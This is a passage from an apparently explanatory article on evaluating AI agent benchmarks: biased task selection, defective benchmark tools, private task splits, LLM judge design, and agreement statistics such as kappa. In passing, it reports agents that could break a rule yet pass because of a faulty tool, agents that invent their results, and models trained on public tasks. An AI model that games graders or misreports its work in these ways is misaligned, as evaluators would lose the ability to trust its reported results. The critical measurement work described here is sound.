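maximize    Σ_t  x_t · Σ_(i<j) p_t(i,j)

subject to  Σ_t  x_t = N
            Σ_(t in f) x_t ≥ 1    for every family f
            x_t = 0               if all pilot models pass task t, or all fail it
```

Here *x_t* is 1 if the release includes task *t* and 0 if it doesn't, and *N* is the size of the release. The term *p_t(i,j)* is 1 if the model in place *i* scored at least as well on task *t* as the lower-ranked model in place *j*, and 0 otherwise. With five pilot models there are ten pairs, so a task can earn up to ten points.

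This rule partly builds the designers' expected ranking into the benchmark. Suppose two pilot models, A and B, try six candidate tasks. A passes only the first three and B passes only the last three, so they are equally good on these tasks. If the designers need four tasks and expect A to be better, the first three earn one point each and the others none, so the rule picks all three of A's tasks and one of B's. If they had expected B to be better, it would have picked all three of B's tasks and one of A's.

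| Tasks used | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| All six candidates | 50% | 50% |
| Four tasks, chosen with A expected to lead | 75% | 25% |
| Four tasks, chosen with B expected to lead | 25% | 75% |

The example keeps two-thirds of the candidates, as *Claw-Eval-Live* does, but the real effect is probably smaller. When one model is much better than another, few tasks reverse their order. The requirement to cover every family also keeps some tasks that the rule would otherwise drop. The bias matters most for nearly equal models, because their wins are split almost evenly and the rule can change which one comes out ahead.

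The rule is reasonable in that a task weak models pass and strong ones fail may have a faulty grader, such as a text search that rejects "seventy-two dollars". But sometimes the weaker model really is better at the task, and the rule penalizes both cases equally. Agreement between the final ranking and the pilot order is therefore only weak evidence that the order was right. The designers could get better evidence by publishing results on all 157 candidates, or by selecting tasks with one group of models and ranking another.

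Excluding tasks that every pilot model fails removes broken tasks, but it also removes the hardest valid ones, so the benchmark contains less of the work that current agents can't do. Claw-Eval's trial runs could have a similar effect if the team treats failure by every model as a sign that a task is impossible.

### When a tool misreports what it did

Reviewers usually read the instruction, the reference answer and the rubric. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, September 2026) instead audited 34 tools that are meant to change data, drawn from four benchmarks. The audit treated each tool's description as a contract that specifies what must be true before a call and what the call should change. For three of the benchmarks, a program recorded the data in a fresh environment before and after calling the tool, then compared the result with the contract. For the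 fourth, MedAgentBench, the researchers compared the descriptions with the code by hand.

They confirmed seven defects in tools:

| Benchmark | Tool | What it should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Writing to a patient's record | Make the change it reports as "executed successfully" | Changes nothing |
| tau2-bench | `refuel_data` | Add mobile data only to active phone lines | Also adds it to suspended lines, and bills for it |
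| tau2-bench | `cancel_reservation` | Release the seats on a cancelled flight booking | Never releases them |
| AgentDojo | `update_scheduled_transaction` | Change the details of a scheduled payment | Can't turn off a recurring payment, but reports an update |
| AgentDojo | `reserve_car_rental` | Store the end time of the rental | Repeats the end time in its confirmation but doesn't store it |
| AgentDojo | `invite_user_to_slack` | Send an invitation to an email address | Ignores the address |
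| MM-ToolSandbox | `venmo_social` | List results in the requested order | Ignores the requested order |

The eighth finding is that the grader in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records, never checks whether a record was changed. Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks require a change, but its designers chose not to carry out any changes, as their paper explains. The agent is instead told that each change succeeded, and the grader accepts that message as evidence. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33%, therefore show how often agents sent the right request. That is worth measuring, but a reader could easily mistake it for how often agents updated records correctly.

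Reviewing the task text doesn't catch such defects because the text contains no mistake. Suppose the shop's refund tool returns "Refund of $72 issued" but doesn't record the refund. The customer's message, the policy and the rubric are all correct. If the grader checks the shop's database for the refund, every agent fails in trial runs and the author will probably investigate. If the grader accepts the tool's reply, good agents pass and bad ones fail, so the task appears to work.

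Checking the database can miss bugs in the benchmark's own tools. In tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the airline grader compares the agent's final database with one produced by the reference solution. Both runs use the same faulty `cancel_reservation` tool, which doesn't release the seats, so the databases match despite the error.

At least one of these defects lets an agent break a stated rule and still pass. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 1,120 tau2-bench tasks whose reference solutions add data to a phone line. They altered each solution to suspend the line, add the data, and then reactivate the line, which breaks the rule against adding data to a suspended line. The grader gave full marks to all 1,120 altered solutions with the faulty tool and failed all of them with a repaired one. None of the original reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, and nobody has measured how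 often agents do. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any published score is wrong because of a defect.

The seven defects in 34 tools aren't a general error rate either, because the team chose two of the benchmarks after finding problems in them. AgentDojo is the exception, since the team eventually examined all 25 of its tools that change data. At least 5 of them don't match their descriptions. The true number may be higher, because the team's checking program caught only 11 of 51 faults planted in real tools, though some of those faults may have had no effect. Most of the original findings came from people reading the code.

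Bellibatlu and colleagues did not examine Claw-Eval. Claw-Eval's second reviewer checks the environment, but the audit of 180 rubrics didn't cover whether the mock services work as described. The service logs might not reveal a problem, because they would record a correct request for a $72 refund even if the service then failed to store it. Li and colleagues start each newly generated service and call its functions before using it, which shows that the service responds but not necessarily that it makes the right changes. A more direct test is to call each tool and then check the data. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend telling the agent about any deliberate simplification.

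### Keeping some tasks secret

Even a flawless task is less useful if models have trained on it. Developers might train on the tasks on purpose, or accidentally by collecting web pages that contain them. Ye and colleagues have published all 300 of their tasks and acknowledge that future models may be optimized for them. They hope that detailed records of each run will expose agents that take shortcuts. But an agent that has practised the kettle task would still look up the order and issue the refund, so its records would show nothing unusual.

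A common defence is to keep some tasks private. Scale AI has published 500 of its 1,000 tasks and withholds the rest. It reports pass rates for the full set and the public half. Because the halves are the same size, the private rate is twice the overall rate minus the public rate. For GPT-5.5, this is 2 × 75.3 − 79.4 = 71.2%.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
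| Muse Spark | 82.4% | 82.0% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 77.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 71.2% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 64.8% | −0.8 |
| o3-pro | 48.8% | 40.2% | 8.6 |

Of the 20 models with both figures, 19 scored higher on the public tasks, and the average difference across all 20 was 5.6 points. Most of them may have trained on the public half, or that half may just be easier. The second explanation fits better, because o3-pro, one of the oldest models in the list, has one of the largest differences, while some of the newest have small ones. A difference far above the average would be a clearer sign that a developer had trained on the public tasks, but the largest is only 4 points above it, so none of the 20 models clearly stands out.

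Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders can question the task with the three tied campaigns because Scale AI published it, but they can't look for similar problems in the private half. The audit of tools also depended on public code. Publishing half of the tasks is a compromise that works best if the same people wrote and checked both halves in the same way. Even the private tasks aren't completely private, because testing a model through its developer's servers requires sending the instructions there, though not the answers.

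New tasks offer similar protection without permanent secrecy, if designers can produce enough of them. Lv and colleagues applied their method to a later set of 11,638 sessions and got 34 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had led GPT-5.5 by 65.8% to 65.0% on the original 281 tasks. GPT-5.5 led by 71.6% to 61.8% on the new ones, but that lead is only about three more tasks passed per run.

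## What is the judge asked, and what is it shown?

A benchmark designer who uses an LLM judge has to decide what question to ask it and what evidence to give it. For the kettle refund, the question could be as broad as "Did the agent complete the task?" or as narrow as "Does the email explain why the shop kept 10%?" The evidence could be the email, the whole transcript or the shop's own records. The two choices depend on each other, because a judge that has only the email can answer the narrow question but not the broad one.

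### Criteria that a model writes for each run

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets 95 everyday tasks that agents carry out using 70 MCP servers. Many of the tasks depend on news, prices or weather, so a stored answer would soon be out of date. Each task instead has key points, which are subtasks that a successful run must complete or conditions it must meet. For a request to summarize today's news in a PDF, these might be finding today's news, summarizing it and creating the file.

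In the published design, one group of students proposed the tasks, completed them and wrote down the key points, and a second group checked their work. The judge receives the task, the key points, the trajectory and descriptions of the tools. It then decides only whether the agent succeeded or failed.

The default scoring software, part of a toolkit called OpenBench, works differently. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that it makes two model calls per task. The first call writes new key points from the task text, and the second grades the trajectory and final answer against them. The software uses the human-written steps only if the first call fails. Its default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, whereas Mo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.

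The criteria can therefore change from one run to the next. For the kettle, one list might require the agent to issue the refund, and another only to tell the customer the amount. Two agents that did the same thing could then get different verdicts. Scores vary a lot when the whole benchmark is rerun, although some of that variation comes from the agents.

Key points written by a model can be as good as human ones. When Mo and colleagues compared the two on Claude Sonnet 4's runs, most judges agreed with human annotators more often with the model's key points. Among judges using the human key points, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the annotators most often. A sensible compromise would be to have a model draft the key points once, have a person check them, and use the same list for every run.

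Even with a fixed list, the judge must decide how strict to be. Mo and colleagues studied the cases where DeepSeek-V3 and the annotators disagreed. In 30% of these cases, the two disagreed about whether the work was complete or only partial, and in another 17.5%, about how much detail to require. More evidence wouldn't necessarily have settled these cases, because the judge and the annotators were applying different standards.

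### One fixed claim at a time

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge less freedom. Each task in Scale AI's benchmark has a fixed list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each claim in a separate call. It receives the task, the claim, the agent's final answer and guidance on how to mark the claim, then labels the claim correct, partially correct or incorrect, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The average of these marks is called the coverage, and the pass mark is 0.75.

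The advertising task with the three tied campaigns has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the start dates and the localities. Scale AI reports that GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign data, so it scored 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a coverage of 0.4. The breakdown makes it easy to see what went wrong, but the score also depends on how the author divided the answer into claims. If the title and abstract had been a single claim, the same response would have scored 0.25.

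The result can also depend on whether the pass rule includes the threshold itself. An agent that misses one of four claims has a coverage of exactly 0.75. It would pass on Scale AI's leaderboard, which requires at least 0.75, but fail under the rule in the paper by Bandi and colleagues, which requires coverage above the threshold. They found that model rankings stayed stable at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

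Asking about one fact at a time should make the judge less likely to reward an answer for being long or polished. However, coverage measures only whether the required facts are present, and the formula doesn't deduct points for false additions. An email that correctly explains the $72 refund and then promises a free replacement kettle could still get full marks.

The judge also receives neither the trajectory nor the tool results, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a fact or guessed it. The rule against questions that models can answer from memory makes lucky guesses less likely. Bandi and colleagues store a reference trajectory for each task, but they use it only to diagnose failures.

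### Six ratings and an average

In MCP-BENCH, Wang and colleagues give the judge more evidence and ask broader questions. First, a program checks whether each tool call names a real tool, has arguments in the right format and runs without an error. The judge, o4-mini, then rates six aspects of the run from 1 to 10:

- **Task completion:** whether the agent achieved the goal, and whether evidence supports its answer.
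- **Tool use:** whether it chose suitable tools and gave them accurate arguments.
- **Planning:** whether it did dependent steps in the right order, and whether it avoided repetition and ran independent steps in parallel.

As evidence, the judge receives both versions of the task, an analysis of how the tools depend on each other, the list of tools, the final answer and a summary of the trajectory. The summary keeps the prompt to a manageable length but can omit details the judge needs.

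A judge's ratings can change when the criteria appear in a different order. Wang and colleagues therefore shuffle the criteria, ask for ratings five times and average the results. This reduces the effect of order, but it can't correct an error that affects all five calls, such as one caused by a summary that leaves out a failed refund.

The published overall scores match a plain average of four parts, one for the program's checks and one for each pair of ratings:

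| | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's checks | 0.995 | 0.921 |
| Task completion | 0.753 | 0.278 |
| Tool use | 0.758 | 0.331 |
| Planning | 0.494 | 0.181 |
| **Published overall score** | **0.749** | **0.428** |

Nearly all models write valid tool calls, so the first part raises every score, including more than half of Llama's total, and does little to distinguish the models. The rating for achieving the goal, on which Llama scored only 0.261, is half of one part, or an eighth of the total. An overall score of 0.428 therefore doesn't mean the model completed 43% of its tasks.

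### Code for the records and one question for the wording

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks in which the judge has a much smaller role. In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket.

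When the agent stops, a coded check computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the database's contents and compares it with the hash of the correct final database. If any record differs, the hashes won't match. The judge then receives the agent's reply and is asked one yes-or-no question, whether the reply says that the preference is subject to availability. The run passes only if both checks succeed.

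The judge checks only this warning, which the agent could word in many ways, and code checks the rest. Like Anthropic, Microsoft advises against requiring a fixed order of tool calls. On average, it attributed only 7.9% of failed runs mainly to the quality of the response.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, on the same principle. Its judge grades qualities such as clear communication only after all required coded checks have passed, and it can't override a failed check.

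This approach requires a controlled environment and a careful author, and it can be too strict. The expected booking contains the exact text "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". If the tool accepts free text, an agent that writes "Quiet room, not near elevators or ice machines" has completed the task, but the hashes will differ. A text search that rejects "seventy-two dollars" has the same problem, except that here the text is in the database.

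Claw-Eval's judge can award partial credit because a yes-or-no question would be too crude for many of the benchmark's tasks, such as designing a web page or giving advice.

### One answer, different verdicts

Suppose an agent looks up order 1182 and reads the refund policy but never calls the refund tool. It then sends the customer this email:

> I have refunded $72 for your kettle. We kept 10% of the price because you had opened the box.

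The amount and the explanation are correct, but the customer hasn't received any money. This is how three of the designs might grade the run:

| Design | What the grader checks | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench's default scorer, with one set of key points | The agent found the order, applied the policy and issued the refund | Trajectory and email | Fail |
| The same scorer, with another set | The agent found the order, worked out the refund and told the customer | Trajectory and email | Pass |
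| MCP-Atlas | The email gives the $72, the 10% deduction and the reason for it | Email | Pass, with a coverage of 1 |
| ThinkingBox | The database matches the correct final state, and the email explains the deduction | Database for the first check, email for the second | Fail, because the refund is missing |

The first verdict also depends on the judge detecting a missing call, which may be difficult in a long transcript. The example is a little unfair to MCP-Atlas, because its scoring suits tasks where the user wants information and the answer is the only output.

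Now suppose the agent does issue the refund, sends the same email and also adds a harmless note to the customer's record. MCP-Atlas would still pass the run, and LiveMCPBench's scorer probably would with either set of key points. But the note changes the database, so a comparison of the whole database would fail the run, even though most human reviewers would probably pass it. Checking only the refund records would avoid this false fail but miss any unwanted changes elsewhere.

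### Tuning the prompt against human verdicts

Designers can also improve the judge's instructions by comparing its verdicts with human ones. *ClawBench* does this for 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, on live websites. (It is not the benchmark of the same name that has a 20% behaviour score.) To avoid placing real orders, its software blocks the final request and records what the agent tried to send.

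The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the task, a record of a person completing it, a record of the agent's attempt, and the blocked request if there was one. The agent's record includes video, screenshots, network traffic, messages, and browser actions. The judge then decides whether the agent completed the task.

The judge's prompt includes specific rules because real websites produce many borderline cases. An agent fails if it can't get past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors), but passes if phone verification stops it after it has completed all the earlier steps. If a purchase is required, the agent must try to pay with the card provided, even though the payment won't go through.

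The *ClawBench* team tuned the prompt on a set of runs that people had already judged:

1. The judge grades every run in the set with the current prompt.
2. If it disagrees with the human verdicts on a small enough share of the runs, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the team takes each disagreement in turn, works out the cause and edits the rules until the judge gives the human verdict on that run.
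4. The judge grades the whole set again, in case an edit has caused new errors.

The process repeats until the judge meets the target or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The tuned prompt needs to be tested on new runs because tuning forces it to agree with the human verdicts on the old ones. Suppose the first prompt matches the human verdict on 80 of 100 runs, and the team adds rules until the other 20 match too. If the new rules fit only the peculiarities of those 20 runs, agreement on new runs may still be 80%. A general rule, such as accepting amounts written in words, should help with new runs, but a rule about one website's checkout page probably won't.

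*ClawBench* reports that the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's, over the full 153 tasks. The paper calls the tuning set "held-out" but doesn't say whether this test included any runs from that set. If it did, the agreement figures are probably too high.

The 85.0% agreement for GPT-5.4 also makes the judge look much better than it was. The published percentages correspond to 10 passes from the judge, 13 from the human reviewers and 23 disagreements, so the judge and the reviewers can't have agreed on a single pass. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewers 91.5% of the time. For Sonnet, the judge passed 51 runs and the reviewers passed 53, including 47 that both passed. A prompt that works well for one agent may therefore work badly for another, so the fresh cases should come from several agents.

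### Judges that collect their own evidence

Better instructions can't make up for missing evidence. One solution is to give the judge tools, so that it can, for example, open a shop's list of refunds before deciding. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agent judges on 155 tasks, with 516 recorded trajectories labelled as successful or unsuccessful. The tasks involve web searches, files and databases, and office documents.

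For every task except the searches, Shi and colleagues started a fresh environment and replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then explore. In one search task, the agent had to find films that opened on the same day in China and the United States, and the judge visited the cited web pages to check the dates.

They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that were real successes with the share of real successes that it passed. A perfect judge scores 100.

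| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.00 | 72.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.49 | 77.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 75.05 | Not tested |

Tools raised the scores of DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini by about 13 points each. With tools, DeepSeek scored higher than Gemini, the best judge without tools, but GPT-5 mini still scored slightly lower than Gemini.

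The average gives equal weight to seven groups of tasks, although one group has 156 trajectories and another has 24. Weighting the groups by size reduces GPT-5 mini's gain to about 9.5 points and raises DeepSeek's to about 13.7. GPT-5 mini's largest improvement was on PowerPoint tasks, where its score rose from 45.05 to 76.28. Its score on database tasks rose by less than two points.

F1 can also make a lenient judge look better than it is. About 45% of the trajectories in the file tasks were successes, so a judge that passed every trajectory would have an F1 of about 62. GPT-5 mini scored 60.41 on these tasks without tools and 67.54 with them.

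The tools helped the DeepSeek judge recognize successful runs much more than they helped it catch failed ones. On file tasks, they reduced the share of successful runs it wrongly failed from 30.5% to 8.6%, but barely changed the share of failed runs it wrongly passed, which went from 49.8% to 49.3%. On database tasks, its false passes fell from 69.8% of failed runs to 56.6%. GPT-5 mini did better on Excel tasks, where its false passes fell from 36.8% to 8.8%.

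Most of the remaining errors came from misinterpreting evidence, not from failing to look for it. Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek's mistakes on file tasks involved misreading a tool's output in about 56% of cases and drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in about 37%.

In one example, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder. It left one copy of each file in place. The judge noticed this and considered whether the task required moving every copy, but decided the agent's reading was defensible. The official checking script required every copy to move. The judge had all the evidence it needed, so a clearer task or rubric would have helped it more than another tool.

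Using tools can make a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.76 without tools to 62.72 with them. More reasoning did not always help either. GPT-5 mini's overall score with tools rose from 72.41 at low reasoning effort to 75.99 at medium, then fell to 73.83 at high.

Agent judges are also expensive. An ordinary judge can reach a verdict in one call, while an agent judge may need many, as well as a rebuilt environment for each trajectory. Shi and colleagues ran every office-document trajectory on its own cloud machine. Because of the cost, they tested only two agent judges on the full benchmark and four more on three of the seven groups. They also excluded office tasks whose final state varied between replays, so the results may not apply to less predictable environments.

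This expense is hard to justify when a program can do the grading. Scripts provided the initial labels for the file, database and office tasks, and people then checked them. Agent judges are easier to justify for open-ended searches, where many answers can be correct and no script can list them all. On the two groups of search tasks, tools raised GPT-5 mini's scores by 5 and 7 points, and DeepSeek's by 9 and 19.

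## How often do automated grades agree with human ones?

A judge's grades need checking even when its prompt and evidence have been chosen carefully. The usual method is to have people grade some of the same work and count how often the grades match. Published agreement rates range from about 70% to 97%, but they are a poor guide to which graders are best, because studies differ in how they measure agreement, what they grade and how they choose cases.

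### Raw agreement, precision and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even if one grader is useless. Suppose people grade 100 runs of the kettle task and pass 90 of them. A judge that passes every run without reading it agrees with them 90% of the time.

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also pass, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge also passes. A judge that passes every run can still score well on both. If people pass 90% of the runs, its precision is 90% and its recall is 100%.

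Cohen's kappa does expose it. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept the same overall pass rate but gave out its verdicts at random:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Chance agreement is the product of their pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. If a model judge passes everything and human graders pass 90%, chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

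Something close to this happened in Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark from Apple for agents that work with images. One of its judges checks whether the simulated user, which is also a language model, behaved plausibly. A human annotator checked the same 100 conversations:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator passes** | 73 | 17 |
| **Annotator fails** | 6 | 4 |

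Raw agreement is 77% and precision is 92%, but kappa is only 0.14. Ma and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rarely the simulated user failed, but that explains only part of it. The judge passed 81% of the good conversations and 60% of the bad ones, and at those rates kappa would be only about 0.21 even if half the conversations were bad. However, the sample included only ten bad conversations, too few for a firm conclusion.

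### The designers' own checks

Ye and colleagues compared Claw-Eval's judges with people on 300 rubric items, 100 each from the general, multimodal and dialogue tasks. Two annotators scored every item and resolved their differences to produce a reference score. Gemini 3 Flash matched that score exactly on 96% of the general items and 95% of the multimodal ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 94% of the dialogue items. Overall, the judges matched the reference score on 95% of items and differed on 15. Given the sample size, the true rate of agreement is probably between 92% and 97%.

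Exact match is a strict standard when a judge can give partial credit, because 0.7 and 0.8 count as a mismatch. But the 95% figure is raw agreement, so how informative it is depends on how much the scores varied. If people gave full marks to 90% of the items, a judge that always gave full marks would agree with them 90% of the time. Either a kappa or a count of how many of the 15 mismatches had too high a score from the judge would settle this. Ye and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for every future type of task.

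*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports very high agreement between human and judge scores, with a kappa of 0.93 on 50 tasks that four experts scored independently. The benchmark has 138 long tasks, such as adding features to a board game, each scored from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the code and text. For visual work, Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades screenshots and recordings, and the final score is the average of the two models' scores.

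How impressive this is depends on the type of kappa. Plain kappa treats scores of 7 and 8 as a complete disagreement, while weighted versions give partial credit for near misses. In *iPrefBench*, a benchmark for phone agents, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared human and judge counts of the unnecessary questions that agents asked. The same counts gave a plain kappa of 0.82 and a weighted kappa of 0.91. *AGENCYBENCH* does not specify which type of kappa it used or report the agreement among the four experts.

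### From single items to whole tasks

A judge that grades 95% of rubric items correctly may grade a much smaller share of whole tasks without an error. Claw-Eval's tasks have 7.2 rubric items on average. If the judge scored all of them and its errors were independent, its chance of grading every item in an average task correctly would be 0.95^7.2, or about 69%.

The real share is probably higher than 69%. The 7.2 items include coded checks, and if the judge scored only half of them, the result would be 83%. Errors also tend to cluster, because a vague rubric or a confusing transcript can affect several items in one task, so the same number of errors affects fewer tasks. Some wrong grades also don't change the verdict. An agent that completes 90% of a task will pass Claw-Eval even if the judge wrongly denies it a small item.

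Ning and colleagues measured agreement on both individual criteria and whole runs. Their tasks have about five criteria each, and an agent succeeds only if it meets them all. On 100 runs, each checked by one annotator, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.89). If its errors had been independent, it would have matched people on every criterion in only about 80% of runs. Yet it agreed with them about success or failure in 97.0% of runs (kappa 0.94).

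An all-or-nothing rule makes a judge's errors less harmful for weak agents than for strong ones. A wrong grade on one criterion makes no difference if the agent has failed another, but a single false fail is enough to turn a successful run into a failure.

### An outside audit of four benchmarks

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit of other groups' benchmarks. They examined pass-or-fail verdicts on 496 tasks, using one agent for each benchmark. Three experts reviewed the user's request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment and the final answer, then decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The official grader disagreed with them on 92 tasks, or 18.5%:

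| Benchmark | Main grading method | Agent | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, retail | Coded checks of the database and the wording | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, claim by claim | MiniMax M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL, version 4 | Coded checks of calls and state | MiniMax M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

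The two benchmarks that use coded checks had a combined disagreement rate of 16%, against 22% for the two that use LLM judges. But coded checks did not guarantee accuracy, since BFCL, which uses them, had a higher rate than MCP-Atlas, which uses an LLM judge.

The BFCL results show how a strict state check goes wrong. On 50 multi-turn tasks, the official grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state didn't match the expected one. Some of those agents had left out a required action. Others had produced a state that differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task. In some cases the test ended before the agent could correct a mistake.

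On tau2-bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were false fails and three were false passes. In one false fail, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected tool calls, and the database was correct. But the grader searched the answer for "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling. The reference answer was wrong, so any agent that answered correctly would have failed.

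In one false pass, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The agent passed because the expected database was the same as the starting one and no other check required a return. This example is less clear-cut because the shop's policy may not have allowed the returns. In that case, the task's author may have wanted the agent to leave the orders alone, and the pass would be correct. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't explain why the expected database contained no returns.

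The audit lists the flight example under the retail tasks, but a question about flight reservations belongs with tau2-bench's airline tasks. At least one task therefore has the wrong label, so readers can't be sure which tasks the 112 include.

The 30.5% figure for LiveMCPBench applies to its default scoring software, which writes new criteria for each run, not to the design that Mo and colleagues published.

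The audit covered only one agent per benchmark, Kimi K2.6 on tau2-bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three, so it can't show how error rates vary between agents. An agent that often finds unusual but valid solutions will get more false fails from a strict state check than one that follows the expected route, so some of the gap between benchmarks may come from the agents.

The experts' verdicts may contain errors too. The review took 89 hours of annotator time, about 10.8 minutes per task. If all three experts reviewed every task, each averaged less than four minutes to read a full record. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because they offer their own benchmark as an alternative. The wrong flight total is easy to verify from the published details, but the overall rate of 18.5% needs confirmation from a group without a competing benchmark.

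### What 95.5% means for Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues' alternative, Tool-Veritas, relies mainly on coded checks. They ran six models on 70 tasks and compared its 420 verdicts with those of experts. The verdicts matched in 401 cases, or 95.5%. In the other 19, Tool-Veritas marked a run as a fail and the experts marked it as a pass.

This agreement looks much better than on the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks were also easier. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time, more often than the official graders did on BFCL and LiveMCPBench. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is still good at about 0.83. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the different tasks and models rule out a controlled comparison.

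The figure also reveals little about LLM judging. Coded checks passed 348 runs, and the judge then rejected only two of them.

Even a small number of false fails can distort a ranking if they fall unevenly:

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas (of 70) | Passed by experts (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
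| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

The experts' grades put Sonnet and MiniMax M3 in a tie for first, two tasks ahead of GPT-4o mini. Tool-Veritas put Sonnet four tasks ahead of MiniMax M3 and eight ahead of GPT-4o mini. Most of the apparent gap between the top five models therefore came from the grader, even though its grades matched the experts' on more than 95% of runs.

### Strict checks and lenient judges on web tasks

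Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, compared coded checks and LLM judges on the same runs. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. In one task, the agent had to find a Google Pixel phone on a classified-ads site and post an offer as a comment. Six experts on web agents labelled the runs as successful or not. The researchers then tested the benchmarks' official coded checks and 12 judges, which differed in their models, instructions and evidence. These are the results for the coded checks and three of the judges:

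| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official coded checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, the judge with the highest recall | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, the judge with the lowest precision | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The coded checks failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, a check written to accept one particular phone listing will fail an agent that finds another suitable one. The judges passed far more of the successful runs, but also many more of the failed ones. Even the best judge was wrong in about three out of ten of the passes it gave.

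Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of a grader's passes to the experts' passes. This ratio is 0.67 for the coded checks and 1.19 for the GPT-4o judge. If an agent succeeded on 30% of tasks, the coded checks would put its success rate at about 20% and the judge at about 36%.

The judges' precision also depended on the tasks. The same GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, which has basic tasks on an office platform, but only 63.0% on the more complex tasks of WorkArena++. No judge was best on all five benchmarks.

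Giving the judge more evidence about the final web page did little to reduce false passes. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge a screenshot of the page, a text outline of it, both, or neither. Precision stayed between 60.7% and 64.5%. Recall improved more, from 73.9% with neither to 86.1% with the outline. The same judge was very poor at detecting harmful side effects, such as an unwanted purchase, and more than nine in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

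These judges use models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. In MM-ToolSandBox, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge passed 34 runs, and human annotators passed 32 of those, for a precision of 94%. But the tasks and instructions were also different, so the newer model may not fully explain the high precision.

Some expert labels could also be too lenient. Gurram found that annotators sometimes passed runs in which the agent had invented its results. The experts who labelled the web runs could open the websites when the screenshots weren't enough, which reduces this risk.

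### The effect of rubrics and reference answers

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied how a judge's accuracy changes with its instructions. They built 3,808 records of workplace requests that require several tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others. Five models wrote sequences of calls for these requests. Six LLM judges then scored each sequence 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls, and whether the calls covered the whole request.

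The judge's marks were checked against those of a program that scored the same four points using a known correct sequence. Alignment is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's marks and the program's. For example, if the program gives 0.75 for the order and the judge gives 0.5, the alignment on that point is 75%.

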